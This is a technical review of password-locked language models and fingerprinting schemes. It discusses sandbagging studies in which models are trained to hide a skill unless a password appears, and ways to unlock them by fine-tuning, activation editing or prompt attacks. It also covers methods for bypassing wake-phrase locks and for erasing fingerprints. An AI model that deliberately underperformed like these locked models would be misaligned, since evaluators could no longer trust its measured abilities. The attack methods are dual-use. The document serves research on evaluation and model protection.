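Later work mostly confirms the 2024 result on larger models. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) locked two copies of Llama-3.3-70B to imitate a model with eight billion weights. One copy underperformed on most tasks, and the other only on hacking challenges. The second copy's "password" was the number of spaces used to indent the list of available tools. Prompting was an unreliable way to unlock the models, but training on one correct demonstration of the task restored full performance in both. Training on tasks that were not locked did not work, so an attacker needs an example of the hidden skill.

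*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) repeated the test on eleven models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, using multiple-choice science questions. Fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103% of the accuracy that models lost without the password.

They also opened the locks without changing any weights, by editing the model's internal activity as it ran. They first found a direction v along which this activity differs depending on whether the password is present. They then replaced each activity vector h with

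h − (h·v)v + t·v

which sets its position along v to t, the value normally seen with the password. In one small model, that position was −28 when locked and +68 when unlocked. Accuracy stayed low until the position had moved about 61% of the way, to roughly +31, and then rose sharply. The lock therefore works like a switch, and the skill behind it is intact. This method recovered 94% to 101% of the gap, but it relied on recordings made with the password. A version that did without them recovered only about 28%. For an attacker who has the weights but not the password, fine-tuning is the better tool.

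Le and colleagues did find one lock that largely resisted fine-tuning. They added "circuit breaking", which trains the model to divert its internal activity whenever the password is absent. Fine-tuning then recovered at most 19% of the gap, while accuracy with the password stayed close to normal.

However, *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) contains nearly the opposite results, for two Mistral models:

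| Accuracy without the password | Plain lock, base model | Plain lock, chat model | Circuit-broken, base model | Circuit-broken, chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer for it | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 39.2% | 21.5% | 55.2% | 34.0% |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |

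Here fine-tuning opened the circuit-broken locks further than the plain ones. The fine-tuning scores had a standard deviation of up to 17 points over five runs, so the outcome probably depends heavily on how the attacker trains. Putting five solved examples in the prompt opened the plain locks further than fine-tuning did, and the researchers' own method of changing the weights reached about 52% on both kinds of lock. Circuit breaking may make a lock harder to open, but the evidence is too inconsistent for an owner to rely on it.

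### Querying a model and training it

Fine-tuning is a strong attack because the locked skill is still in the weights, as with SudoLM. An attacker who can train the model only has to change its default behaviour, which is much easier than teaching it the skill.

Customers of a fine-tuning service can do this without seeing the weights, so an owner who offers fine-tuning on a locked model should assume that customers can unlock it.

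If attackers can only send queries, the owner has a better chance of keeping a skill locked, but an ordinary password lock is still weak. In one study, He and colleagues locked one skill at a time in three models with seven or eight billion weights, training them to refuse requests for that skill without the password. Simple tricks, such as claiming an emergency, failed. An automated search for effective prompts got past the refusal in 68% to 97% of attempts, depending on the model and the skill. Long prompts full of invented example exchanges worked in 12% to 92% of attempts. These figures count any reply without refusal phrases as a success, even if the answer is wrong, and the strongest attacker in the study could practise on an exact copy of the model.

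The same attacks succeeded at most 5% of the time against He and colleagues' account-based system. The researchers had trained the model to keep refusing even when its internal activity was deliberately disturbed. Better training can therefore make a lock much stronger against people who only send queries.

Password locks also interfered with one another. The maths model scored 0.40 on maths problems before any locking. With only maths locked, it scored zero without the password. After the team locked database queries as well, its maths score without the password rose to 0.35, so the maths lock had nearly stopped working.

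### Identity Lock

*Identity Lock* (Su, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a lock for a company that fine-tunes a model on private data through a provider such as OpenAI. The company accesses its model with an API key, a code that identifies its account to the provider. If the key leaks, a stranger can query the model and extract confidential information. Su and colleagues assume this stranger knows some kind of prompt lock exists, but doesn't know the secret phrase and can't train the model.

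The company adds a wake phrase such as "Hey! SylphicMind!" to the start of 90% of its training questions and keeps the correct answers. It leaves the phrase off the other 10% and changes their answers to "Sorry, I don't know," so the model learns to refuse any question without the phrase. When the team varied the share of refusals, about 10% gave the best accuracy for authorised users.

On six open-weight models, the share of questions answered without the phrase was usually below 5%, though it reached 14% once. The team defines this measure as the share of correct answers, but ordinary models score 100% on it even where their accuracy is only 44%, so it must count any answer that is not a refusal. The team also trained a lock into GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service. That lock let through 1% of multiple-choice questions but 19% of medical conversations.

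The models usually lost little accuracy for authorised users, and GPT-4o mini improved from 70% to 77% on one test. On the same test, however, Mistral-7B's accuracy fell from 51% to 36%, and it refused about one question in six even with the correct phrase.

The lock also opens to phrases that merely resemble the real one:

| Real wake word | What the attacker tried | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|
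| Vivid | Bright | 99.8% |
| Vivid | Vibrant | 100% |
| Vivid | Spark | 33.1% |
| Vivid | Random characters | 3.5% |
| SylphicMind | EtherealMind | 99.8% |
| SylphicMind | AiryIntellect | 0.2% |
| SylphicMind | Spark | 0% |

Su and colleagues correctly conclude that invented words are safer, but one of their three synonyms for the invented name still opened the lock almost completely. The refusal examples contain no wrong phrases, so the model never learns to reject a close one. Adding near misses, as Greenblatt and colleagues did, might help. Su and colleagues argue that repeated guessing would trigger many refusals and attract attention, but an attacker who started with "Bright" would have needed only one guess.

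The tests cover guesses at the phrase but not the prompt attacks that got past He and colleagues' password locks. The company would also need to check that the stranger cannot train the model. If the leaked key permits fine-tuning, training on a few correct answers without the wake phrase might remove the lock. If the company's software adds the phrase automatically, the same leak could also expose the phrase.

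### Authority Backdoor

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Authority Backdoor*, consider a more capable adversary who has stolen the complete model file, and aim to make that copy useless without the owner's hardware. Tiny manufacturing differences make each chip respond differently to a test signal, and in their design this response determines a small pattern that the device adds to every image. They experiment only on image classifiers, not language models.

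The network is trained on images with the pattern, which have correct labels, and images without it, which have random wrong labels. A ResNet-18 network trained this way classified 94.13% of images correctly on CIFAR-10, a test with ten kinds of object, when the pattern was present. Without the pattern, accuracy fell to 6.02%, below the 10% expected from random guessing.

The team then attacked its own lock. Using the stolen network and correctly labelled images, a program adjusted a patch until adding it to an image restored the right answer. The patch brought accuracy back to 94.26%, so the basic lock failed against a thief who suspected it existed.

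Their remedy is randomised smoothing. They train the network on images with added random noise of strength σ. To classify an image, they make many noisy copies, run the network on each and take the most common answer.

| Network and test | Version | With the owner's pattern | With no pattern | With the attacker's patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Basic | 94.13% | 6.02% | 94.26% |
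| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Smoothed | 78.48% | 14.34% | 14.18% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | Basic | 53.03% | 5.76% | 14.10% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | Smoothed | 18.52% | 12.18% | 12.86% |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | Basic | 85.20% | 6.50% | 86.15% |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | Smoothed | 60.88% | 31.95% | 28.10% |

Smoothing stopped this attack but greatly reduced accuracy for authorised users. On Tiny ImageNet, the owner's pattern raised the smoothed network's accuracy by only about six percentage points, so the network was of little use even with the pattern.

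Yang and colleagues call the smoothed lock "certifiable", and the certificate has a precise meaning. For a given image, no change smaller than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A)

can alter the smoothed answer. Here p_A is a lower bound on the share of noisy copies that receive the most common answer, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all colour values. With σ = 0.9 and p_A = 0.9, R is about 1.15. If colour values run from 0 to 1, turning one black pixel white is a change of √3, or about 1.73, which is already too large for the guarantee to cover.

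The guarantee cannot cover every possible patch. The owner's pattern has to turn a wrong answer into a right one, so for any image it unlocks, it must change the image by at least R. Other patches of that size may also work. The results include accuracy under one attack but not the size of R for the test images. The guarantee also applies only to the vote over noisy copies, so it does not hold if a thief with the file runs the network once, without the noise or the vote.

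The certificate also doesn't cover changes to the weights, which the thief in this threat model is free to make. Yang and colleagues tested this separately by taking a network with extra training to resist fine-tuning and fine-tuning it on 100 ordinary images for ten rounds. Accuracy without the pattern fell from 0.55% to 0.15%, although they describe the change as a small increase. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since a thief could use thousands of images and train for much longer. A language-model version would also need a new definition of a "small change" to the input, because text consists of separate tokens instead of colour values that can shift slightly.

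## Can a secret phrase show that a model was copied?

A fingerprint helps an owner recognise a copied model but, unlike Authority Backdoor, doesn't try to make the copy useless. The owner trains the model to give a particular reply to a secret phrase, then sends that phrase to a suspect model. If the suspect gives the same reply, it probably descends from the owner's model. In Li and Kim's re-test, the fingerprint survived later training far better than SudoLM's gate did. Other researchers have had much worse results on some models, and the secret itself seems to matter less than the fingerprint's designers intended.

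### Three questions about copying

People often confuse three questions that call for different evidence.

| Question | What the owner looks for | Usual tool |
|---|---|---|
| Did an AI write this text? | A statistical pattern in the text | Text watermark |
| Did someone train this model on my model's answers? | Traces of marked answers in what the new model writes | Watermark in the answers that a service sends out |
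| Did someone fine-tune this model from my weights? | Something the copy inherited with the weights | Model fingerprint |

A common kind of text watermark is added as the model writes. Before each token, a secret rule splits the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list, and the software raises the scores of the green tokens. A detector checks whether a text contains more green tokens than chance would produce. Xu and colleagues point out in their survey that a thief who has the weights can run the model without this software and produce unmarked text. Developers can train the model itself to favor green tokens so that copies inherit the watermark, but the signal fades quickly under further training.

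A secret-phrase fingerprint is poorly suited to detecting distillation, which means training a new model on another model's answers. Ordinary customers never send the phrase, so the answers they collect will rarely contain the fixed reply it triggers, and a model trained on those answers has little chance to learn that reply.

Comparing two models' weights directly can mislead an owner about whether one was fine-tuned from the other. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* measured the average distance between the weights of Llama-2-7B and those of 14 other models. Three unrelated models were between 115 and 145 away, while eleven models descended from Llama-2-7B ranged from 0.7 to 189 away. Llemma, a descendant trained for mathematics, was farther from Llama-2-7B than any of the unrelated models. More recent methods compare features of the weights that fine-tuning barely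 changes, but the owner still needs the suspect model's weights, and a company that only offers a query service can keep those private.

### Building the fingerprint

The developers of Instructional Fingerprinting prepare the training data in four steps:

1. They make up a secret from classical Chinese text, Japanese Pokémon names and random tokens from the model's vocabulary. Most experiments use ten secrets.
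2. They put each secret into an instruction template. The simple template adds only the word "FINGERPRINT" after the secret. The dialogue template is a short chat in which a user asks an assistant to decrypt the secret and gives the hint that it is a fingerprint message.
3. They pair every secret with the same reply, ハリネズミ, the Japanese word for hedgehog. In the dialogue template the assistant introduces it with "Based on my fingerprint, the message is:".
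4. They add five ordinary instructions with normal answers for each secret. These "regularisation examples" keep the model from turning into one that produces nonsense.

Training a model with 13 billion weights on ten secrets and 50 ordinary examples takes less than a minute on one A100, a processor common in data centres.

The developers checked whether these secrets survive later training only because it never includes such rare characters. They found pieces of the secrets in at least some of the fine-tuning datasets.

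### Three ways to train it

The simplest variant is full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the model's weights until it memorises the replies. The owner can later check a suspect model by sending it the secret phrases, which needs only black-box access.

The embedding-only variant trains only the table that a language model uses to convert each token into a list of numbers, called the token's embedding. All the other weights stay fixed. The check again needs only black-box access, but the model had trouble memorising the secrets, and its general abilities suffered even more than under full fine-tuning.

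The adapter variant also adjusts only the table but adds a small private component. If e is the embedding of a token, the adapter replaces it with

e + e·A·B

where A is a matrix with d rows and d′ columns, B has d′ rows and d columns, d is the length of the embedding, and d′ is much smaller. With d = 4,096 and, for illustration, d′ = 16, the two matrices together hold about 131,000 numbers, while a single full matrix would need almost 17 million. The owner publishes the model with its altered table and keeps A and B secret.

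To check a suspect model, the owner applies the private adapter to that model's embedding table and combines the result with their own copy of the remaining weights. If this combination answers "hedgehog", the table came from the fingerprinted model. The check requires the suspect's embedding table, so it cannot work through a query service.

This design also makes the fingerprint very hard to lose, because the check ignores everything the copier changed outside the embedding table. Fine-tuning with LoRA usually leaves the table unchanged, and then the check must succeed. It doesn't succeed on every model, however. When the developers applied Llama-2's adapter to the embeddings of GPT-J, an unrelated model, the reply did not appear.

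### Persistence in the original experiments

The developers measure persistence with the fingerprint success rate:

FSR = (1/n) × Σ 1[M(xᵢ) = y]

n is the number of secrets, xᵢ is one secret in its template, y is the fixed reply, and M(xᵢ) is the model's answer. The expression in square brackets equals 1 if the answer matches y and 0 if it doesn't. A model that gives the right reply to four of ten secrets has an FSR of 40%.

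The team fingerprinted 11 models with 6 to 13 billion weights, then fine-tuned them as a customer might. They fine-tuned ten of the models in five separate runs on different instruction datasets, and the eleventh, Vicuna, in one run on about 73,000 conversations. The table gives the simple template's success rates after fine-tuning.

| Method | Ten models | mT5-11B | Access needed for the check |
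|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter | 100% | 100% | The suspect's weights |
| Full fine-tuning | 32–44% | 78% | Queries only |
| Embedding only | 40–48% | 76% | Queries only |
| Older attack with the trigger "cf" | 0% | 6% | Queries only |

The adapter also worked with a single secret and only five ordinary examples. That fingerprint survived fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B on all five datasets.

The results in this table are disappointing for cases where the owner can only query the suspect model. The team had planned to claim ownership only at a success rate of 100%, and neither query-only variant came close.

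Two changes fixed most of the problem. The developers had been training the model to predict the whole example, including the secret. The loss for that is

−log p(x, y) = −log p(x) − log p(y | x)

and its first part makes the model memorise random characters, which is hard to do and has no other use. Dropping that part leaves only the reply to learn. They also switched from the simple template to the dialogue. With the simple template the loss often started above 3, which corresponds to a typical probability of less than 5% per token. With the dialogue it started at around 1, or about 37%. The dialogue looked more like text the model already knew, so training had less to change.

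With both changes, all the fingerprints planted by full fine-tuning remained in 11 of 12 tests, which covered four models and three datasets. In the other test, on a model called Amber, 75% remained. Query services often choose each token partly at random, and customers may be unable to turn this off. With this randomness, the average success rate was still between 87.5% and 100%.

The fingerprint seems to do little harm to the model's other abilities. In Li and Kim's re-test, Llama-2-7B's MMLU score rose from 41.83 to 42.51, its arithmetic score rose from 13.87 to 17.21, and its score for open-ended conversation stayed at 6.32. The original team also saw small improvements and suggested that the ordinary examples had made the model better at following instructions.

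### Does it survive in other hands?

Li and Kim tested the variant with full fine-tuning and the dialogue template because it suits an owner who can only send queries. All eight secrets still worked after fine-tuning on Alpaca, Dolly or GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that they expected to change the weights more. They also successfully implanted the fingerprint in Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, but checked those two only before any further training.

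They then tried pruning, which removes the weights that appear to matter least. A copier might prune a model to make it smaller or to damage a hidden behaviour. The team set the smallest weights to zero in the two main kinds of layer, attention and feed-forward, then fine-tuned the pruned model on Alpaca.

| Removed from attention layers | Removed from feed-forward layers | Secrets that worked after pruning | After pruning and fine-tuning |
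|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40% | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| 40% | 40% | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| 40% | 50% | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| 50% | 50% | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

The only method that completely erased the fingerprint was removing half the model's weights and then retraining it. Li and Kim say they chose pruning levels at which the model should still handle language in general. But they give no test scores for the pruned models, so it is unclear how much quality a copier would lose this way.

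Xu, Han and Xing (2025), in *EverTracer*, got very different results. They were developing a competing fingerprint and used this one for comparison. It worked perfectly on all four of their models before any changes. After further fine-tuning, these shares of the secrets still worked:

| Dataset for further fine-tuning | Falcon-7B | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 50% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
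| ShareGPT | 25% | 0% | 75% | 0% |
| Dolly | 50% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The zeros for Llama-2-7B contradict the results of the other two teams, who both measured 100% for this model on Dolly. Xu, Han and Xing also pruned Llama-2-7B in four ways, and each erased the fingerprint, even though they removed only 5% or 20% of the weights. Their pruning tool removes whole groups of connected weights, while Li and Kim removed scattered individual ones, so the percentages are not directly comparable.

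The way the teams planted the fingerprint most likely explains the fine-tuning results. Xu, Han and Xing used LoRA to reduce computation and did not compare it with full fine-tuning. In the original paper's comparison on Llama-2-7B, LoRA damaged the model's abilities less than full fine-tuning did, but its fingerprint was easier to erase. But LoRA is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because in the *EverTracer* tests all the secrets in Mistral-7B still worked after training on Alpaca or Dolly. A publisher relying on the method should plant the fingerprint with full fine-tuning, then fine-tune a few copies on different datasets before release to see whether it lasts.

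### How often the reply appears without the secret

A fingerprint should stay hidden until the owner checks for it. If a model keeps producing the Japanese word for "hedgehog" for no apparent reason, someone who copied the model may notice and train it to stop, which would remove the fingerprint.

The developers looked for such leaks by having four fingerprinted models write 2,000 texts each from an empty prompt. Only one of the 8,000 texts contained the reply. Llama-2-7B wrote it, so the rate for that model was 0.05%. That text may not have been a leak, since it explained what the Japanese word means and went on to discuss a tropical fruit.

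Li and Kim repeated this test on Llama-2-7B and found the reply in 0.7% of the texts, or about 14 out of 2,000. Part of the difference could come from how they generated the text. They say they used deterministic decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely token, for all their tests. But that would have produced the same text 2,000 times from an empty prompt, so they must have sampled at random here, perhaps with different settings from those in the original test.

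Ordinary questions can also set off the reply. *CTCC* (2025), which proposes a competing fingerprint, reports a 2.4% false activation rate for Instructional Fingerprinting. The team that developed Instructional Fingerprinting had found no false activations on ordinary instructions.

Li and Kim then tried prompts that came closer and closer to the real one:

| Prompt | Number of trials | Reply appeared |
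|---|---|---|
| Empty | 2,000 | 0.7% |
| The words "fingerprint message" | 2,000 | 1.4% |
| Ordinary text in the original template | 112 | 50.9% |
| Ordinary text with a note that it comes from a fingerprint | 112 | 47.3% |
| A new random secret in the original template | 8 | 100% |
| A new random secret with the same note | 8 | 100% |

The table follows Li and Kim's example prompts rather than their written descriptions, which swap the two templates and call the ordinary text a "random secret". The mix-up makes little difference to the conclusion, because the rates are almost the same for both templates.

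Each 100% figure comes from only eight prompts. If the true rate were 70%, eight hits out of eight would still happen about once in 17 tries. The rates near 50% are more reliable because they are based on 57 and 53 hits out of 112.

These results are worse than the original ones, but the developers' own tests also found some false matches. After fine-tuning on Dolly, their Llama-2-13B gave the fingerprint reply to 35.7% of inputs similar to the secret ones, and Llama-2-7B gave it to 19.6%. In the other ten tests the rate was below 1%. All the original models had been fine-tuned further before these tests, whereas Li and Kim describe testing the fingerprinted model itself. Further fine-tuning may make a model less likely to give the fingerprint reply to similar inputs while it still responds to the true secrets, which would explain some of the gap.

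The adapter variant leaks much less. Without the private adapter, the published models never gave the reply, even to the true secrets, so a copier can't discover the secrets by querying them. With the adapter attached, 9.2% of similar inputs triggered the reply.

### Secret or template?

The false activations probably occur because the model learns to recognise the template more than the secret. Every secret is different, but they all appear in the same few sentences and lead to the same reply. Those sentences are much easier to learn than a string of random characters because they consist of familiar words in a fixed order.

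Li and Kim had tried to prevent this with the eight near misses in their training data, which put false secrets in the same template with the reply "The fingerprint is a random message." Clarke and colleagues used 100,000 contrasting examples of this kind to tie the German answers to "Michael". With only eight, the model could memorise which strings were false and treat any new gibberish as a fingerprint, and it behaved this way in all 16 trials.

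Li and Kim examined the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one, to see what the model responds to. They compared a prompt containing a true secret with one containing a wrong secret that also triggered the reply. With both prompts, the model focused strongly on the first token of the template after the secret in all nine attention patterns they examined from the last three layers.

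This evidence fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. Both prompts produced the reply, so the comparison lacks a case in which the model received the template and answered normally. About half of the 112 ordinary texts would have provided such a case. High attention to a token also doesn't show that the token causes the answer. Li and Kim call for more validation. Sending the true secrets without the template would be a more direct test, but neither team has published one.

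Two other results also suggest that the reply often doesn't depend on the exact secret. Xu, Han and Xing randomly deleted a tenth of the characters in each fingerprint prompt, which would damage almost any long secret. The reply still appeared 75% of the time on Llama-2-7B and 92.5% on Llama-3-8B. In the original experiments with the simple template, the developers also trained models on the word "FINGERPRINT" without a secret. With full fine-tuning, that version kept 32% to 40% of its success rate across the 11 models. Adding the secrets barely helped ten of them, which kept 32% to 44%, but it raised mT5 from 38% to 78%.

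The template alone doesn't explain the reply, because ordinary text in the template triggered it only half the time, while gibberish did so every time. The model seems to have learned something like "odd characters in a request about fingerprints", a much broader trigger than the eight strings the owner chose.

### The effect of longer training

Li and Kim tested whether more training would sharpen the fingerprint. They trained on the same 128 examples for three, five or eight passes, then generated 2,000 texts from an empty prompt.

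| Passes through the data | Final training loss | Texts containing the reply | Total appearances of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.7% (14 texts) | 17 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.8% (16 texts) | 52 |
| 8 | 0.24 | 0.9% (18 texts) | 59 |

Li and Kim conclude that longer training makes leaks more likely, but their experiment shows only that it makes them more conspicuous. The number of texts with a leak rose from 14 to 18, a difference that could easily be chance. The total number of leaks rose from 17 to 59, mostly because the model repeated the word within a text, and a text that repeats the same Japanese word three times is easier to notice than one that mentions it once. Longer training also brought no benefit here, because three passes were already enough for all eight secrets to work.

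### What false activations mean for the proof

A false activation is bad for secrecy, but it doesn't by itself lead to a false accusation. All the activations above happened in models that really did carry the fingerprint. An owner who gets the "hedgehog" reply with a slightly wrong secret has still found a marked model. A false accusation would require an unmarked model to give the same reply, and the original team never saw this in the 11 models they tested before fingerprinting. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Ownership*, found no match in unmarked versions of three newer models either. (Whether a dishonest owner could plant a fingerprint in someone else's model is a separate problem.)

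The secret's weak role affects how an owner should count matches. All eight secrets share a template and a reply. If the model is responding mainly to the template, the correct replies will tend to appear or disappear together, and the eighth match will add little evidence to the first.

The result can also depend on how many correct replies the owner requires. The original team required all the secrets to work, so Amber, with 75% working, would not have been identified as a copy. Sun and colleagues counted a single correct reply out of eight as a match. That rule would still identify Amber, as well as Falcon-7B in the *EverTracer* tests, where as few as two of the eight secrets still worked. Neither rule would identify the Llama models with 0%.

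Sun and colleagues also propose a fingerprint with no secret phrase. They train the model to end its answers on one subject, such as maths, with a conclusion that connects its ideas in one of a few secret patterns, for example a particular way of relating a calculation to its result. The pattern lies in the meaning, so the model can express it in different words and with different grammar. The owner then asks M ordinary questions on that subject and counts the answers that follow one of the patterns. Unmarked models sometimes do so by chance, at a rate of at most p₀, so the owner needs more matches than

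M·p₀ + √( (M/2) · ln(1/α) )

rounded up to a whole number, where α is the accepted risk of a false match. With 100 questions, p₀ = 0.0295 and α = 0.001, the two parts are 2.95 and about 18.6, which gives a threshold of 22. The calculation assumes that chance matches occur independently from one question to the next. In the team's own tests, this method recognised the marked model in all 57 combinations of model and modification. It also addresses the question of distillation. A model trained on the marked model's answers passed the threshold even when only 5% of those answers were about the chosen subject.

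## Would a fingerprint settle an ownership dispute?

An owner who gets the secret reply from a suspect model knows who planted it, but a judge or a platform that hosts models has only the owner's word. Either would want to know how often an unrelated model gives the same reply, and whether the claimant's fingerprint was in the model before anyone else's. The test also has to work when the company running the suspect model tries to make it fail.

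### The chance of a false match

Suppose an owner tests n secrets and claims a match if at least m of them produce the right reply. Let p be the chance that an unrelated model gives the right reply to one secret. If the replies are independent of one another, the chance of a false match is

P = Σ C(n, j) · p^j · (1 − p)^(n − j), added up from j = m to j = n

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j secrets out of n.

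Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2024), in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, require two right replies out of ten. In their tests, the chance that an unmarked model would give the expected reply was below 0.001. With p = 0.001, the formula gives 0.0000448, or about one in 22,000. Other choices give very different results:

| Secrets tested | Right replies required | False match if p = 0.001 | If p = 0.01 | If p = 0.1 |
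|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0.0045% | 0.43% | 26% |
| 100 | 2 | 0.46% | 26% | 99.97% |
| 100 | 20 | Practically zero | Practically zero | 0.2% |

More secrets make the test safer only if the owner also requires more right replies.

The formula fails if the replies depend on one another, as they probably do in Instructional Fingerprinting because of its shared template and reply. In the extreme case, an unrelated model gives either all the right replies or none. The chance of a false match is then p, which is one in 1,000 instead of one in 22,000. Requiring all ten replies to be right would not lower it.

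This could happen without any copying. Suppose two publishers follow the published recipe, including its "hedgehog" reply. Each publisher's model would probably pass the other's test, because new secrets in the original template also triggered the reply in Li and Kim's re-test.

One remedy is for the owner to draw the reply to each secret at random from a list of k possibilities. An unrelated model's replies don't depend on the draw, so on average they match at most one time in k. A match on one secret also doesn't make a match on the next more likely, however the model behaves, because the owner draws each reply independently.

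### Whose fingerprint came first?

A low false-match rate shows that a fingerprint is in the model, but not that the claimant made the model. Li and Kim trained a second fingerprint into a fingerprinted model, using different secrets and a different reply, and both fingerprints then worked. Someone who copies a model can therefore add their own fingerprint and demonstrate it convincingly to a judge.

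Russinovich and colleagues would settle ownership disputes by looking at the earliest public version. Suppose a publisher releases a model, a first company fine-tunes it and adds its own fingerprint, and a second company fine-tunes that model. Both the publisher and the first company can show a working fingerprint in the final model. The publisher's fingerprint also works in the first company's model, but the first company's fingerprint is missing from the publisher's original release.

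The rule is less useful for a model that its owner never released, such as Mistral's leaked model. A thief could add a second fingerprint and publish the model first, so the earliest public version would contain both fingerprints. The owner would need some other dated record.

Instructional Fingerprinting proposed a central registry where publishers would deposit their fingerprints. A deposit made before release would settle whose fingerprint came first, but Li and Kim point out that the registry could leak the secrets. They tested two kinds of further training that an adversary could carry out with leaked secrets. One taught the model a different reply to the secrets, and the other changed the probability the model assigned to the fixed reply. Each reduced the fingerprint's success rate to 0%.

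A registry could store a cryptographic hash of the secrets instead of the readable secrets themselves. A hash is a short code that is easy to compute from a text but infeasible to turn back into the text. In a dispute, the owner would reveal the secrets and the registry would check that they produce the stored hash.

That protects the secrets only until the dispute. Once an owner has shown them in court, anyone with a copy of the model can train them away, so Li and Kim conclude that each fingerprint works for only one open test and that the owner must then plant a new one. But the owner can do that only in future releases, because the copies other people already have contain only the old fingerprint.

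### Chain & Hash

A dishonest claimant may not even need to train the model. They could ask someone else's model a few questions, write down its answers, and present the pairs as a fingerprint they had planted. Chain & Hash, which Russinovich and colleagues developed at Microsoft, makes this harder by taking the choice of answers away from the claimant. It has three main steps:

1. The owner writes a set Q of questions, usually ten, and a list R of 256 short answers such as "Sure" or "Without a doubt".
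2. For each question q, the owner computes a hash of q together with all of Q and R. The last byte of the hash is a number from 0 to 255, which picks the answer from the list.
3. The owner trains the model to give those answers.

In a dispute, the owner reveals Q and R, and anyone can recompute the answers. Changing one question changes the hash for every question, so a claimant can't adjust the pairs one at a time. The chance that ten answers chosen in advance all match the hashes is (1/256)^10, or about one in 10^24.

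The two-out-of-ten rule weakens this protection considerably. A claimant could find ten questions that another company's model already answers with phrases from the list. Each answer has a one in 256 chance of matching its hash, so about one set of questions in 1,500 would have at least two matches. A computer could try slightly different wordings until one set passed. Requiring all ten answers to match would prevent this, but an honest owner might fail if the model no longer gave some of the answers. A judge could instead require proof that the claimant deposited a hash of the questions before the disputed model appeared, since nobody could then have chosen them to fit it.

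Russinovich and colleagues tested the method on four models with up to 13 billion weights. After training, the average probability of the expected answer was between 93.8% and 100%. Most general test scores changed by less than 2%, although one model's score on school maths problems fell by 6%.

They also tested what happens when a host adds its own system prompt, as most companies do. An instruction to talk like a pirate made the fingerprint fail completely unless training had included varied system prompts. With that training, questions made of random tokens kept a strength above 99%, and natural questions averaged 82.8%. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the strength of Instructional Fingerprinting fell below 0.01% with most of the unusual prompts and below 4% with one that only asked for courteous answers, so an ordinary product could hide that fingerprint by accident.

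Fine-tuning weakened Chain & Hash but rarely removed it. The team calculated that an owner would need at most 35 queries for a 99% chance of getting two different right answers in 47 of 48 combinations of fine-tuning and system prompt, and 270 in the other. Extra queries also give an unrelated model more chances to match. At p = 0.001, the chance of a false match is about 0.06% with 35 queries and roughly 3% with 270, compared with one in 22,000 for a single round of ten.

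### Thousands of secrets in one model

If each secret works only once, an owner can plant a great many in advance. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) cautiously assume that every secret becomes public after one test. Their method, Perinucleus sampling, uses the opening words of an ordinary English sentence as the secret and a slightly unusual next word as the reply.

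To choose the reply, the owner ranks all possible next tokens by probability and sets aside the most likely ones, which together account for 80% of the probability. The owner then picks the reply at random from the next k tokens, with k = 3 in the main experiments. For a sentence saying that proteins "play a vital role", the reply begins with "as", which is sensible but not the most likely continuation. On average, the unmarked model gave the chosen token a probability of 1.4%. Because these replies are already fairly plausible, training has to change the model less than it would with random ones.

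The team planted 24,576 fingerprints in Llama-3.1-8B without a significant loss of general ability. When the fingerprints paired natural sentences with random replies, performance fell sharply beyond 256 fingerprints. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, more than 60% of 8,192 Perinucleus fingerprints still worked. With 1,024 fingerprints, 77% survived, compared with 8.9% for random replies. While planting the fingerprints, the team limited how far the weights could move from the original model's. Without that limit, 97.1% of the 1,024 survived, but the average score on general tests fell from 61.1 to 58.0.

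The random choice of replies also gives a bound on false matches. If the owner tests M secrets and requires m right replies,

P(false match) ≤ exp( −(2/M) · (m − M/k)² )

With k = 3, requiring six right replies out of ten gives a bound of 24%, which is too high to be convincing. Requiring 60 out of 100 lowers it to less than one in a million. An owner with 8,192 secrets could run that larger test about 80 times before running out. The bound is pessimistic, since most unmarked models in the team's tests gave the expected reply a probability well below 0.1.

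An owner with many secrets can also use them to find out who leaked a model. The owner gives each customer a copy with a different random selection of the secrets, then checks which customer's selection best matches the leaked copy. Customers might pool their copies and suppress any reply that differs between them, so some secrets have to appear in several copies. In a simulation with 2,048 copies and three colluding customers, the owner nearly always identified at least one of the three once there were more than 2,048 secrets in total, or about 500 per copy. This method would suit a company like Mistral, which had shared its internal model with early-access partners.

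### When the host resists

Fine-tuning and system prompts can weaken a fingerprint by accident, but a host accused of copying has a reason to defeat it deliberately. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) tested ten recent schemes against such a host. The schemes included Chain & Hash, Instructional Fingerprinting and Perinucleus, the last of which several of the researchers had helped design.

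In their threat model, the host has the weights and runs a query service. It knows how the fingerprinting method works but not the owner's random choices. It can change the model and how the service produces answers, but has no equally good model to use instead. The owner can only send queries. The host succeeds if the fingerprint queries fail while ordinary users still get good answers. The team measured answer quality with four standard tests.

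They found four weaknesses and made four recommendations, which correspond closely:

| Weakness | Schemes affected | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| The check looks for one memorised reply | 7 | Don't base the check on exact memorisation |
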